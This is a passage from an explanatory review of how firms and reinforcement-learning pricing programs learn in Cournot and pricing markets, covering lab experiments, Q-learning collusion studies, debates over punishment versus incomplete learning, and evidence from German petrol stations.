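| Periods 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 68.5 | 2.08 | 26.7 |
| Collusive outcome | 0.1 | 69 | 0.1 | 49 |
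| Nash outcome | 3 | 40 | 2.67 | 23.3 |
| Competitive outcome | 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

In the first 50 periods, output was closer to the competitive level than to the Nash level, as in the shorter experiments. It then fell below the Nash level without settling there. The researchers had divided the students into twelve separate pools, six for each market size, and median output fell in all twelve from the first block of 400 periods to the last.

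The pairs came close to full collusion, although the median overstates how close. Their average profit in the last block was lower, at 56.6, because some pairs colluded only part of the time. The groups of three colluded much less. Their median profit in the last block was only about an eighth of the way from the Nash profit to the collusive one, and just one group colluded perfectly.

Fifty periods took a little over three minutes in Friedman and colleagues' experiment and more than an hour in earlier ones. People behaved much the same over those periods in both cases. Friedman and colleagues conclude that people needed more rounds of results, and that extra time to think made little difference.

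### Following cuts as well as increases

To find out what had changed, Friedman and colleagues estimated how strongly three things influenced a student's next quantity. The first was the highest quantity in the market, which belonged to the top earner whenever the price was above cost. The second was the average of the other firms' quantities. The third was whether the student's own previous change had raised or lowered their profit.

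In the first 50 periods, a student in a pair whose rival produced more closed an estimated 60% of the gap between their quantities in the next period, while a student whose rival produced less closed about 1% of it. In the last 50 periods, the figures were 42% and 32%. In groups of three, the estimated effect of the highest quantity fell from 0.66 to zero, and the effect of the others' average rose from about zero to 0.56.

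The students therefore went on copying each other, but they began to copy cuts as well as increases. Friedman and colleagues call the new rule matching, in which a firm moves towards the average quantity of the others, whatever they earned. When one firm cuts its output, matchers soon cut theirs too and everyone's profit rises, whereas imitators don't follow because the firm that cut earns less than they do. Matching also makes cheating unprofitable. In a two-firm market, a firm that leaves the collusive outcome earns 109 for one period, but once its rival has matched the larger quantity, each earns 60 instead of the 69 they earned by colluding.

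After someone broke away from collusion, everybody in the group almost always earned less than the Nash profit for a while before the group returned to colluding. In pairs, the average length of a collusive spell grew from 24 periods in the first block to 174 in the last, while the time needed to restore collusion fell from 68 periods to 14. In groups of three, collusive spells grew from 3 periods to 67, but restoring collusion took about as long at the end as at the beginning.

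A quiz at the end of some sessions suggests that students cut output without having worked out their best responses. Students were paid for correctly identifying which of two quantities would earn more against given quantities from the other firms. None of the 24 students who took the quiz realised that, when the others produced the Nash quantity, the Nash quantity would earn more than the competitive one. Yet all twelve students from two-firm markets knew that a firm could gain by producing more while its rival held back. They mostly avoided doing so until the last few periods of a block, so they were evidently thinking ahead to some extent. The estimates cannot distinguish students who match a rival out of habit from those who match deliberately to discipline the rival, because both leave the same record.

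Matchers can settle at any common quantity, so something besides matching must have lowered output. In some markets, one student cut output and waited for the others to follow. The estimates also show some influence of a rule that leads to collusion without anyone intending it, though this result was fragile in the groups of three.

### Win-continue, lose-reverse

Under this rule, called win-continue, lose-reverse, a firm needs to know only its own last two quantities and profits. It is the simple individual learning that the Berlin team had simulated alongside its experiment. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Through Trial & Error to Collusion*, studied it in detail. Each period, a firm changes its quantity by one small step, with

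next step = step size × sign of the last change in quantity × sign of the last change in profit.

The sign is +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall. A firm that produced less therefore cuts production again if it earned more, and raises production if it earned less.

Suppose two firms face the demand and costs of the four-firm market from the earlier sections. The collusive quantity is 24.75 per firm, the Nash quantity 33 and the competitive quantity 49.5. Both firms cut output from 34 to 33, and each firm's profit rises from 1,054 to 1,089. Both cut again, to 32, and earn 1,120 each. They continue down to 25, where each earns 1,225. At 24 each earns 1,224, so both start raising output, and they then move back and forth between 24 and 26. Because the firms cut at the same time, the price rises twice as much as it would if only one cut. Producing less therefore looks profitable to both, although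 neither would gain by doing it alone.

This argument assumes that the firms move in step. If they start with different quantities, the rule first brings those quantities together, as the table shows for two firms that have just cut output from 30 and 24.

| Period | Quantity, firm A | Quantity, firm B | Profit, firm A | Profit, firm B | Next step, A | Next step, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
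| 1 | 29 | 23 | 1,363 | 1,081 | Cut | Cut |
| 2 | 28 | 22 | 1,372 | 1,078 | Cut | Raise |
| 3 | 27 | 23 | 1,323 | 1,127 | Raise | Raise |
| 4 | 28 | 24 | 1,316 | 1,128 | Cut | Raise |
| 5 | 27 | 25 | 1,269 | 1,175 | Raise | Raise |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 1,260 | 1,170 | Cut | Cut |
| 7 | 27 | 25 | 1,269 | 1,175 | Cut | Cut |
| 8 | 26 | 24 | 1,274 | 1,176 | Cut | Cut |
| 9 | 25 | 23 | 1,275 | 1,173 | Cut | Raise |
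| 10 | 24 | 24 | 1,224 | 1,224 | Raise | Raise |

When both firms cut output, the larger one benefits for longer because it sells more units at the higher price. The smaller firm's profit falls first, so it starts to expand while the larger firm is still cutting, as in period 2, and the gap between their outputs narrows by two steps. When both expand, the larger firm reverses first, which narrows the gap again. From period 10 on, the firms move together around the collusive quantity.

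The outcome changes if the same firms, in the same market, take turns, so that each judges its step before the other moves. A firm that goes from 25 to 26 while its rival stays at 25 increases its profit from 1,225 to 1,248, so it keeps expanding. Each firm gains from its own increases until both produce 33, when one more step would lower its profit from 1,089 to 1,088. Friedman and colleagues credit Huck, Normann and Oechssler's articles of 2003 and 2004 with showing that the rule leads to the collusive outcome when firms move simultaneously and to the Nash outcome when they alternate.

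Huck and colleagues proved the collusive result for two firms and simulated markets with up to ten. With a small chance of random moves, identical firms always reached the collusive outcome. Without random moves, no two-firm markets got stuck at other outcomes, but 2.7% of four-firm markets and 20.2% of ten-firm markets did. If one firm took steps twice as large as the others', total output still fell to the collusive level, but that firm ended up with twice the others' share.

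Not every version of the rule leads to collusion. In an earlier draft, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1998) also considered firms that set the size of each step by how much their profit had changed per unit of output. In a continuous approximation of that process, the firms converged to the Nash outcome, probably because their steps shrink to nothing as they settle, so neither firm's movement distorts what the other learns.

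### Two firms and four firms over 1,200 periods

Friedman's markets had two or three firms and an unusual demand curve, and both extreme outcomes were at the edges of the range students could choose from. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, 2015), a comment on that study with the same main title, repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with the straight-line demand of the Berlin experiment. Six markets had two firms and six had four. The periods again lasted four seconds and people saw the same kind of graph, but they kept the same rivals for all 1,200 periods, which should have made collusion easier. The table gives averages per firm.

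| | Quantity, two firms | Profit, two firms | Quantity, four firms | Profit, four firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periods 1–50 | 37.2 | 728.5 | 29.1 | 112.1 |
| Periods 1–400 | 34.8 | 884.8 | 25.6 | 123.2 |
| Periods 401–800 | 29.5 | 1,098.3 | 22.8 | 204.7 |
| Periods 801–1,200 | 29.3 | 1,134.6 | 22.2 | 221.8 |
| Collusive outcome | 24.75 | 1,225.1 | 12.375 | 612.6 |
| Nash outcome | 33 | 1,089.0 | 19.8 | 392.0 |
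| Competitive outcome | 49.5 | 0 | 24.75 | 0 |

With two firms, average output again started above the Nash level and fell below it. Three of the six pairs sustained collusion and the other three settled near the Nash outcome, so the average describes neither group well. Oechssler and colleagues regard this as a successful replication. It confirms that pairs can learn to collude from results alone, but many do not, even with 1,200 periods and a fixed rival.

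None of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive. Output declined for about 600 periods and then levelled off above the Nash level. Three markets stayed near the competitive outcome throughout. The other three reached the Nash level at least some of the time, and one came close to the collusive outcome around period 800 before drifting back. After 1,200 periods of seeing their rivals' results, the firms were still earning little more than half of the Nash profit.

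Breaking away from collusion would have raised a firm's profit by 56% in the four-firm markets and by 58% in Friedman's two-firm markets, where collusion was common, so the temptation to cheat does not explain the difference between them. Matching may work less well in larger groups. In a pair, a firm that cuts output by 3 units lowers its rival's target by 3. Among four firms that each match the average of the other three, the same cut lowers each rival's target by only 1, and the firm that made the cut then raises its output back towards theirs. It would have to keep producing less than the others for a long time before they joined it. With only six markets of each size, the experiment cannot rule out collusion among four firms, but it does show that more experience alone is often not enough to produce it.

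### Imitators and best responders in the same market

*Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly* (Schipper, 2005; journal version 2009) models a market in which some firms always imitate the most successful firm, and the rest always choose the best response to the other firms' output in the last period. The imitators end up earning more than the optimizers, even though they know less.

The four-firm market used so far is a poor example here because its constant marginal cost lets imitators push the price down until no firm makes a profit. Suppose instead that the price is 90 minus total output and that producing q units costs a firm q²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. Each firm then earns 337.5 if all four produce the Nash quantity of 15, and 162 if all four produce the competitive quantity of 18. Two of the firms are imitators and two are best responders.

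All four firms start at the Nash outcome. One imitator then produces 22.5 by mistake, which lowers the price from 30 to 22.5. That imitator earns 253.1 while the others earn 225.0 each, so the second imitator copies it. The best responders cut their output because their rivals now produce more. The market settles with the imitators producing 22.5 and earning 253.1 each, and the best responders producing 11.25 and earning 189.8 each.

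Every firm now earns less than at the Nash outcome, but neither kind has a reason under its own rule to change its output. The imitators already earn the most, so they have no more profitable firm to copy. If a best responder also produced 22.5, the price would halve and its profit would fall to zero.

Schipper proves that the market can come to rest only where all the imitators produce the same quantity, the best responders make a best response, and the imitators earn at least as much as the best responders. The two groups earn the same only at the Nash outcome. If a resting point like the one in the example exists, the Nash outcome is never the only stochastically stable one, so imitators earn more on average over the long run, though the theorem does not establish how much more. In one of Schipper's examples, every resting point is stochastically stable, including the Nash outcome. Schipper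 expects the result to fail if imitators remember earlier periods.

An opponent cleverer than Schipper's best responders might try to lead an imitator into mistakes. Duersch and colleagues studied how far even the best possible opponent can get ahead of an imitator in symmetric two-player games. In the 2012 version of their paper, they prove that an opponent can build up an unlimited lead only if relative payoffs have the structure of rock-paper-scissors. In that game, an imitator that has just lost to paper plays paper next and loses to scissors, then plays scissors and loses to rock, and so on forever.

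Two-firm Cournot markets have no such cycle. With the demand and costs of the Heidelberg pairs, and as long as the price is above zero, one firm's lead over the other in a single period is

lead = own quantity × (99 − own quantity) − rival's quantity × (99 − rival's quantity).

Each quantity therefore has a fixed score, which is highest at the competitive quantity of 49.5, and the firm with the higher score earns more. Whenever the opponent earns more, the imitator copies its quantity, and after that only a quantity with a higher score can beat the imitator. If the imitator starts at the Nash quantity, the opponent's total lead cannot exceed 272.25 however long they play. This is the highest score, 2,450.25, minus the Nash quantity's score, 2,178, and it equals a quarter of what a firm earns in one period at the Nash outcome.

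An imitator can be unbeatable in this sense and still earn no profit, because an opponent that gains the full lead over it has moved both firms to the competitive outcome.

### When firms can change their rules

In Schipper's model, firms can never change their rules, but Schipper conjectured that if they could occasionally switch to a more successful rule, imitators would take over the market. Ding and colleagues' 2025 model allows such switches, much as new managers might review how a company sets its output. In this model, a market made up entirely of best responders can also last.

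Each firm in the model either imitates the top earner or plays a best response. From time to time, a firm may reconsider which rule to use. It compares the average profit each firm has earned since that firm last reviewed its rule, and it may adopt the rule of the firm with the highest average. It can choose only rules that some firm is already using. Without mistakes, all firms would eventually use the same rule, either playing best responses at the Nash outcome or imitating at some common quantity.

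Suppose that all the firms in the original four-firm market are imitators at the competitive outcome. One firm switches to best response by mistake and halves its output. As before, it earns 153.1 while the other three earn 306.3 each, so imitation is more profitable in that period. But if the other firms had already imitated for nine periods without profit, their ten-period average is only 30.6. The best responder has used its new rule for one period, so its average is 153.1. The other firms may therefore adopt best response, and if all of them do, one firm's mistaken switch is enough to move the market to the Nash outcome.

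The best responder wins this comparison because its average leaves out the bad periods. If firms compared profits over the same period, they would stay with imitation. Ding and colleagues describe a second way for firms to switch to best response, which does not depend on comparing different periods. A firm may change its rule before it gets a chance to change its quantity. All four firms then still earn nothing, so the two rules look equally good, and the others may switch to best response by chance. They must do so before anyone's output changes, but stochastic stability counts only mistakes, so such coincidences do not add to the count.

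The group can return to the competitive outcome in just as few steps. If one of four best responders at the Nash outcome switches to imitation, it sees every firm producing 19.8 and keeps producing that amount. The others earn the same profit as it does, so they may adopt its rule. Once all four are imitators, a single mistake in choosing quantity can move them to the competitive outcome.

If mistakes about rules are rarer than mistakes about quantities, the only stochastically stable outcomes are best responders at the Nash outcome and imitators at the competitive one. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, imitators can also remain at many other quantities, which they can reach by way of the Nash outcome. In a four-firm market where the price is 90 minus total output, for example, imitators at the Nash quantity of 15 would copy a firm that moved to 24, since it would earn 216 and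 they would earn 202.5. With all four at 24, the price is zero and each loses 288. If one firm then cut its output to 10, the collusive quantity, it would earn 30 while the others lost 96 each, and they would copy it too. In theory, firms can therefore reach the collusive outcome by imitation alone, after first producing far too much.

The students in Santa Cruz gave up imitate-the-best after a few dozen periods of low profits, but they did not switch to best response, which few of them understood even after 1,200 periods. Ding's firms can choose only between those two rules, so the model explains how best response can survive alongside the threat of imitation but not how the students learned to collude. A model of that process would also have to include the rules "matching" and "win-continue, lose-reverse".

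## Reinforcement learners that see only their own rewards

The students who learned to collude could see what their rivals had produced and earned. Programs that learn only from their own profits can also end up with high prices, as the simulated firms using win-continue, lose-reverse did. Most research on such programs uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually favours those that have brought the highest rewards. In a market model, the reward is the firm's own profit. Some programs also receive their rivals' prices or output from the last period, but never their rivals' profits, so they cannot copy the top earner.

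In Vriend's simulations, firms that learned alone moved to the Nash outcome. Reinforcement learners have ended up anywhere from near the collusive outcome to slightly past the competitive one. Researchers disagree about why their prices are high when they are. The programs may have learned that a rival would punish a price cut, or they may have failed to discover that a price cut would raise their profits.

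### How Q-learning works

Most of these studies use Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each state it can be in and a column for each action. The state is whatever the program remembers, usually the prices or quantities that all firms chose in the last period. Each cell, Q(s, a), estimates the total future profit from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards, with later profits counting for less. After each period the program updates the one cell it has just used:

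new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next state).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the newest result gets. The discount factor δ sets how much a profit in the next period is worth compared with the same profit now.

In the two-firm market from the Heidelberg experiment, each firm earns 1,225 at the collusive outcome and 1,089 at the Nash outcome. Suppose a cell holds 20,000, the firm earns 1,225, and the best cell in the next state holds 24,000. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new estimate is 1,225 + 0.95 × 24,000 = 24,025, and the cell's value rises to 0.85 × 20,000 + 0.15 × 24,025 ≈ 20,604.

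A program that always took the action with the highest value would never learn about the others, so it must sometimes choose at random. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let the probability of a random choice shrink as e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods played. In their main experiment β was 0.000004, so the programs still chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million.

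A program without memory has a single row in its table, so it cannot react to what its rivals did. With one period of memory, it can learn to respond to a rival that cheats. In the two-firm market, a firm that leaves the collusive outcome for its best response gains 153 in that period. If both firms then spend two periods at the Nash outcome, the cheater loses 136 in each, or 252 in total after discounting, which is more than it gained. A program with δ = 0 would still cheat, because it gives no weight to future losses.

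Under certain conditions, Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy when the environment's rules stay the same. A market with several learners breaks this assumption, because each firm's rivals keep changing their behaviour. Researchers therefore have to run the programs to see what behaviour they settle into.

### From Cournot firms to pricing programs

In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found that Q-learning firms usually produced less than the Nash quantity, though they seldom colluded fully. Their markets had two to six firms. The price was 40 minus total output, each unit cost 4 to make, and each firm could produce any whole number of units from 0 to 40. With two firms, total output is 18 at the collusive outcome, 24 at the Nash outcome and 36 at the competitive one.

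Some of these firms had no memory and cared only about the current period, so they could not punish a rival or be deterred by the threat of punishment. Yet according to Calvano and colleagues, they cut output even further below the Nash level than the far-sighted firms with memory did. Waltman and Kaymak presented Q-learning as one of the few models that could explain collusion without punishment. Calvano and colleagues instead took the result as a sign that the firms had failed to learn what was best for them.

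Calvano's team therefore examined the programs' strategies as well as their prices. In the basic version, two firms sold slightly different products, each costing 1 to make, and chose among 15 prices. The Nash price was about 1.47 and the collusive price about 1.9. Each program remembered both prices from the last period, which gave 225 states and 3,375 cells. The team ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and stopped a session once both programs' preferred prices in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. At mid-range settings this took 850,000 periods on average.

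They measured the result by the profit gain,

profit gain = (average profit − Nash profit) / (collusive profit − Nash profit),

which is 0% at the Nash outcome and 100% at the collusive one. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, it ranged from 70% to 90%. The table shows how it changed in variations on the main experiment.

| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms, 15 prices | 85% |
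| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, 100 prices | 70% |
| Two firms, large random changes in demand | 70% |
| One firm repeatedly enters and leaves | below 60% |
| Two firms, discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 16% |

Firms in larger markets also have larger tables, which take longer to explore. When three firms had more time to explore, the profit gain rose from 64% to nearly 75%. The 16% gain for impatient firms is negligible, because the lowest available price above the Nash price would already give 12%.

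To test for punishment, the team waited until the programs had settled and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. In more than 95% of cases, the program that was forced to cut its price lost money overall, typically 3–4% of its discounted profits. After a small forced cut, both programs priced even lower in the next period, as they would in a price war but not if they were simply drifting back to their old prices.

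### The same test with quantities

*The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025) repeated this analysis in a Cournot market, which makes it easier to compare with the literature on imitation. The simulations had two firms, a price of 91 minus total output and, in the symmetric version, a unit cost of 19. Total output is 36 at the collusive outcome, 48 at the Nash outcome and 72 at the competitive one. With one period of memory, the Q-learners produced about 40 in total and earned a joint profit of about 1,275, compared with 1,152 at the Nash outcome and 1,296 at the collusive one. Their profit gain was therefore about 85%, the same as in Calvano's main experiment.

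Without memory, the same programs ended up very close to the Nash outcome. Nothing else about the market had changed, so this is good evidence that memory mattered here. Martin and colleagues also forced each firm to deviate once to its best response. In more than 60% of simulations neither firm could gain by deviating, but in the rest at least one could.

The result for firms without memory contradicts Waltman and Kaymak's. Both studies used Q-learning in Cournot markets with two firms, so the difference must come from details such as how the programs explored and how fast they learned. Critics of this literature have focused on those details.

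### Punishment or incomplete learning

In a 2023 paper, Calvano's team called collusion "genuine" if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and "spurious" if the programs have failed to find a profitable price cut. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin had argued for the second explanation. They simulated firms that store and sell electricity, and found that Q-learners earned more than they would at the Nash outcome. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), they attributed the extra profit to imperfect exploration and saw no sign of sophisticated strategy.

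Spurious collusion can arise because programs explore less over time. While they still choose at random, a price cut may look unprofitable because the rival happens to be charging a low price. If exploration ends before the program has tried the cut often enough against a rival that charges a high price, the program keeps its wrong estimate. *Learning to Charge More* proves that high prices can become permanent in this way once firms stop experimenting, for any number of firms and any finite list of prices. It also gives a lower limit on the probability that high prices emerge. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes simulations in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude.

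John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes instead varied which cells the program updates. A standard Q-learner updates only the cell for the price it charged. Their alternative also works out what every other price would have earned in that period and updates those cells too. Sellers that ignored future profits ended up at competitive prices when they had this extra information. Without it, they could stay close to the monopoly price, even though the threat of later punishment could not deter them from cutting prices.

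The results of Calvano and colleagues are hard to explain by incomplete learning alone. Their programs without memory also updated only one cell at a time, yet came close to Nash prices. In the main experiment, both programs played best responses to each other in about half the sessions, and across all sessions a program that was not playing a best response lost only about 0.2% of its future profit on average. Programs that explored more played best responses more often, while profits remained high. If the high prices came only from too little exploration, more exploration should have lowered them.

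A forced price cut is weaker evidence of how the high prices arose. It puts both programs in a state they have rarely visited since exploration faded, so the rival's low price there could be left over from an earlier stage of learning. That low price would still make cheating unprofitable, but the programs might have reached high prices for some other reason. Researchers were still examining this question in October 2026, in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, an audit of how Q-learning pricing agents punish each other.

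Hiding rivals' prices gives a more direct test, because a program cannot punish a price cut it does not see. *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) simulated three or five sellers that used neural networks instead of tables. The sellers' prices settled well above the competitive level, and hiding rivals' prices made no significant difference. When the sellers could see each other's prices, they charged more on average than a monopolist would. Successful colluders would have no reason to charge that much, so these programs had probably not finished learning.

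Each explanation is therefore right about some programs, and a high price alone is not enough to tell which kind of program produced it. Memory and patience sustain high prices in the experiments by Calvano's and Martin's teams, but the short-sighted firms in Waltman and Kaymak's study, and the sellers who could not see each other's prices, must have earned high profits for another reason.

### The time it takes to learn

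A second criticism is that although Q-learners can collude, this may not matter. In their 2022 working paper *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel saw "no immediate reason for alarm". The later journal version argues that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales too long to matter for the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 periods ahead counts for 0.6% of its value today. A firm that discounts this heavily would not adopt a program for profits that arrive 850,000 periods later, which is 97 years if a period lasts an hour.

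den Boer and colleagues also object that every competitor in these simulations is committed to the same algorithm. A firm that could choose its software freely might prefer a program that exploits a Q-learner while it is still learning.

Calvano's team had acknowledged both problems in 2020. They pointed out that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms could train their software in simulations before using it. To see how much of this training would carry over, they took programs that had already learned and gave them new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned worked only with its old partner. The new pairs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, without random exploration.

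Newer methods also learn faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023, since revised) cites a 2026 study by Frick in which programs that choose from a continuous range of prices reached high prices after much shorter training than standard Q-learning needs. This weakens the objection about speed. The objection about identical software still stands, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* adds that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

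### Experiments that happen at the same time

Programs can also reach high prices by experimenting in step, as firms using win-continue, lose-reverse did when they cut output together. According to *Learning to Charge More*, Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza showed that independent reinforcement learners can come to synchronise their actions without being designed to.

A short calculation for the two-firm market shows how much this matters. Suppose both firms produce q and keep making small changes of similar size, and let r be the correlation between their changes. It is 1 if they always move together, 0 if their changes are unrelated and −1 if they always move in opposite directions. When a firm raises output by one small unit, its profit changes by 99 − 3q because of its own move. On average its rival's output changes by r at the same time, which lowers the firm's profit by r × q.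 The firm's own records therefore show no gain from a change in either direction when

99 − 3q − r × q = 0, or q = 99 / (3 + r).

| Correlation between the firms' changes | Quantity at which changes stop appearing to pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24.75 (collusive) |
| 0.5 | 28.3 |
| 0 | 33 (Nash) |
| −0.5 | 39.6 |
| −1 | 49.5 (competitive) |

A firm that learns only from its own results can therefore move toward any of the three benchmarks, depending on how its rival's experiments relate to its own. It reaches the Nash quantity only if the two firms' experiments are unrelated.

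Hansen, Misra and Pai studied sellers that used an "upper confidence bound" rule, which picks the price with the best mix of high past profit and remaining uncertainty. The rule makes no random choices, so two identical copies that get similar results tend to try prices in the same order. Random noise in profits can break this link. Schlechtinger and colleagues and Taywade and colleagues report that prices in the study were high when profits contained little noise. With more noise, the results became indistinguishable from the Nash outcome.

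### Learners that reach the Nash outcome

Some learners in Cournot markets reach the Nash quantity. The simplest program Taywade and colleagues tested was a bandit algorithm that records only the average profit from each quantity it has tried, and nothing about its rivals. It chooses the quantity with the highest average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. When two firms used it in Waltman and Kaymak's market, total output matched the Nash level. With three to six firms, output mostly fell between the Nash and competitive levels, and with 100 firms in a larger market, it slightly exceeded the competitive level.

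These are averages over 100 runs, and single runs varied widely. In a market with two firms and a unit cost of 2, the Nash quantity was 12.7 per firm. The firms averaged 12.5 and 12.9, but with standard deviations of about 5, so many runs ended far from the Nash outcome. Individual firms had done much the same in the simulations by Protopapas and colleagues.

Two faster versions permanently discard quantities that look poor. One compares three broad ranges of quantities, keeps the best and divides it again, settling after about 300 periods. The other starts from single quantities and repeatedly drops those furthest from the current best. Both usually led to output below the Nash level. In the market just described, firms using the version with ranges produced an average of 10.9 each, compared with the collusive quantity of 9.5.

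Early choices against random rivals may explain this. In Waltman and Kaymak's two-firm market, the most profitable quantity against a rival that picks at random from 0 to 40 is 10, compared with 12 at the Nash outcome and 9 at the collusive one. A program that discards large quantities while its rival is still choosing at random may never learn that 12 would have been better later. This is incomplete learning again. Punishment cannot be the cause, because these programs have no memory.

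Shi and Zhang (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning In Cournot Games*, studied policy gradient learning, in which a firm continually adjusts its behaviour in the direction that raises its expected profit. They proved that these firms reach the Nash outcome if the game is concave (roughly, each firm's profit has a single peak) and either the demand curve is a straight line or there are only two firms. Taywade and colleagues report that Xu (2020) simulated Waltman and Kaymak's market with firms that could choose any quantity in a continuous range and used a formula instead of a table, and that these firms also reached the Nash outcome.

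In *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, Possnig analyses a different class of reinforcement learners with the opposite tendency. Their policies can settle at a collusive equilibrium and never settle at the Nash one. The two theorems do not conflict, because they concern different policies and settings, but neither describes reinforcement learning in general.

### Exploring more when profits are low

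Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, prove that one kind of learner is certain to collude in the long run under some conditions. Besides tracking rewards, each firm in their model has a belief about how its rivals respond to recent events, and plays close to the best response to that belief.

Learning proceeds in long rounds, during which nobody changes strategy. After a round, a firm may test statistically whether what it observed fits its belief. If the belief fails the test, the firm draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the firm usually keeps it but occasionally explores by drawing a new one anyway, with

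probability of exploring = ξ^f(V).

Here ξ is a small number, V is the total discounted profit the firm expects, and f is a function that increases with V. A firm that expects high profits therefore explores less often.

The tests eventually reject wrong beliefs. When every firm's belief is roughly correct, each firm plays nearly a best response to the others, so the market is close to an equilibrium. A repeated market has many equilibria, and the exploration rule determines which of them lasts. Suppose ξ is 0.01 and the market has two firms. In one equilibrium, f(V) is 5 for one firm and 1 for the other. In another, it is 2 for both. In the first, the poorer firm explores after 1% of the tests that its belief passes. In the second, each firm explores after only 0.01% of them. The second equilibrium therefore lasts about 50 times as long, although its total f(V) is lower.

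As ξ approaches zero, the difference grows without bound. Wang and Wu prove that if all firms use the same f, the stochastically stable outcomes are those in which the worst-off firm does as well as possible. A designer can shift the outcome in one firm's favour by giving it a different f, because a firm that explores more readily disrupts every outcome it finds unsatisfactory.

In a Cournot market, this rule leads to collusion. Firms that remember enough past periods can produce less than the Nash quantity and punish any cheating with several periods at the Nash outcome. This works if the punishment lasts long enough for the lost profit to exceed the largest gain from cheating. In the two-firm and four-firm markets used so far, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain the collusive outcome if firms are patient. Such an equilibrium gives every firm more than the Nash profit, so the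 outcome that is best for the worst-off firm must do so too. If all firms have the same costs, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the collusive level.

The theorem requires patient firms, a long enough memory, fairly accurate observation of everyone's output and suitable learning settings. A longer memory never makes the selected outcome worse for the worst-off firm, as the firms judge it. The firms must also know enough about the market to calculate best responses, start and end their rounds together, and replay the opening periods many times to collect data. Wang and Wu list these demands among the limits of their method, and add that the number of states grows rapidly as memory gets longer. Like other results on stochastic stability, the theorem does not establish how long the firms would take to reach the selected outcome.

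The firms in Wang and Wu's model pay close attention to their rivals but do not copy them. When a rival expands from the Nash outcome and earns more than an imitator, the imitator expands too. Wang and Wu's firms instead treat the expansion as evidence about how the rival behaves, and use it to work out what is best for themselves. Information about rivals therefore pushes imitators towards the competitive outcome but helps these firms sustain collusion.

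### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is much scarcer than evidence from simulations. The best-known study, by Assad and co-authors (2024), examines German petrol stations. Stations do not announce when they adopt pricing software, so the researchers inferred adoption from changes in how stations set prices. They found that margins rose where stations adopted the software, as Martin and colleagues and Schlechtinger and colleagues report. Prices and margins climbed only after some time, which Assad and co-authors interpret as a sign that the programs had gradually learned to collude. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

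The last comparison is the most informative because a single adopter should also have gained if the software had only helped a station predict demand. The slow rise also fits the simulations, in which programs need time to learn.

The researchers did not see the software, however, so they could not tell whether it used reinforcement learning, followed fixed rules or received regular adjustments from its supplier. Two stations with the same supplier may not have learned separately. The researchers also inferred adoption from stations' pricing behaviour, so they may have wrongly counted some stations as adopters. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that pricing software can weaken competition than that programs learning from their own rewards are responsible.

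### What moves the outcome

Learning from one's own experience does not lead to any single outcome. In the work on reinforcement learners, several features of the programs and the market shift it:

- **Memory and patience.** Programs that remember their rivals' last actions and value future profits can learn to punish cheating, which keeps prices high.
- **Exploration.** Programs that stop exploring too early can get stuck at high prices that they would abandon if they knew more. Exploration that depends on profit favours outcomes that satisfy the worst-off firm.
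- **Timing.** Experiments that coincide make joint restraint look profitable to each firm, while unrelated experiments lead towards the Nash outcome.
- **What each result teaches.** A program that also works out what its other options would have earned is less likely to overlook a profitable price cut.
- **The number of firms and actions.** More firms usually mean less collusion. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), Timo Klein let two Q-learners take turns setting prices. With few prices to choose from they settled on a collusive price, and with more they increasingly moved through cycles that still kept prices above the competitive level.

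## Reinforcement learners that share experience, policies or demonstrations

The programs in the previous section learned only from their own rewards. Engineers often let agents in a group learn from each other as well, mainly to save time, since what one warehouse robot discovers can save the others from searching for it. Agents can share in four ways, which differ in what an agent receives and what makes it change its behaviour.

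| Channel | What an agent receives | What makes it change |
|---|---|---|
| Shared records | Other agents' observations, actions and rewards | Its own estimate of how much reward an action brings |
| One network | The same policy as every other agent, trained on everyone's records | Updates that each use one agent's own reward |
| Copied weights | The policy of a more successful agent | A ranking of agents by reward |
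| Watching | A view of other agents at work | Its own reward |

Copying weights is the only one of the four methods that resembles imitate-the-best, because it is the only one in which agents compete on reward. In the other three, an agent uses what others did to learn how to increase its own reward.

### Training on other agents' records

Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a policy, which sets the probability of each action, and a critic, which estimates future reward. After each action the agent calculates

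surprise = reward + discounted estimate for the next situation − estimate for the current one.

A positive surprise makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The agent then does the same with every other agent's records, using its own critic and multiplying each update by

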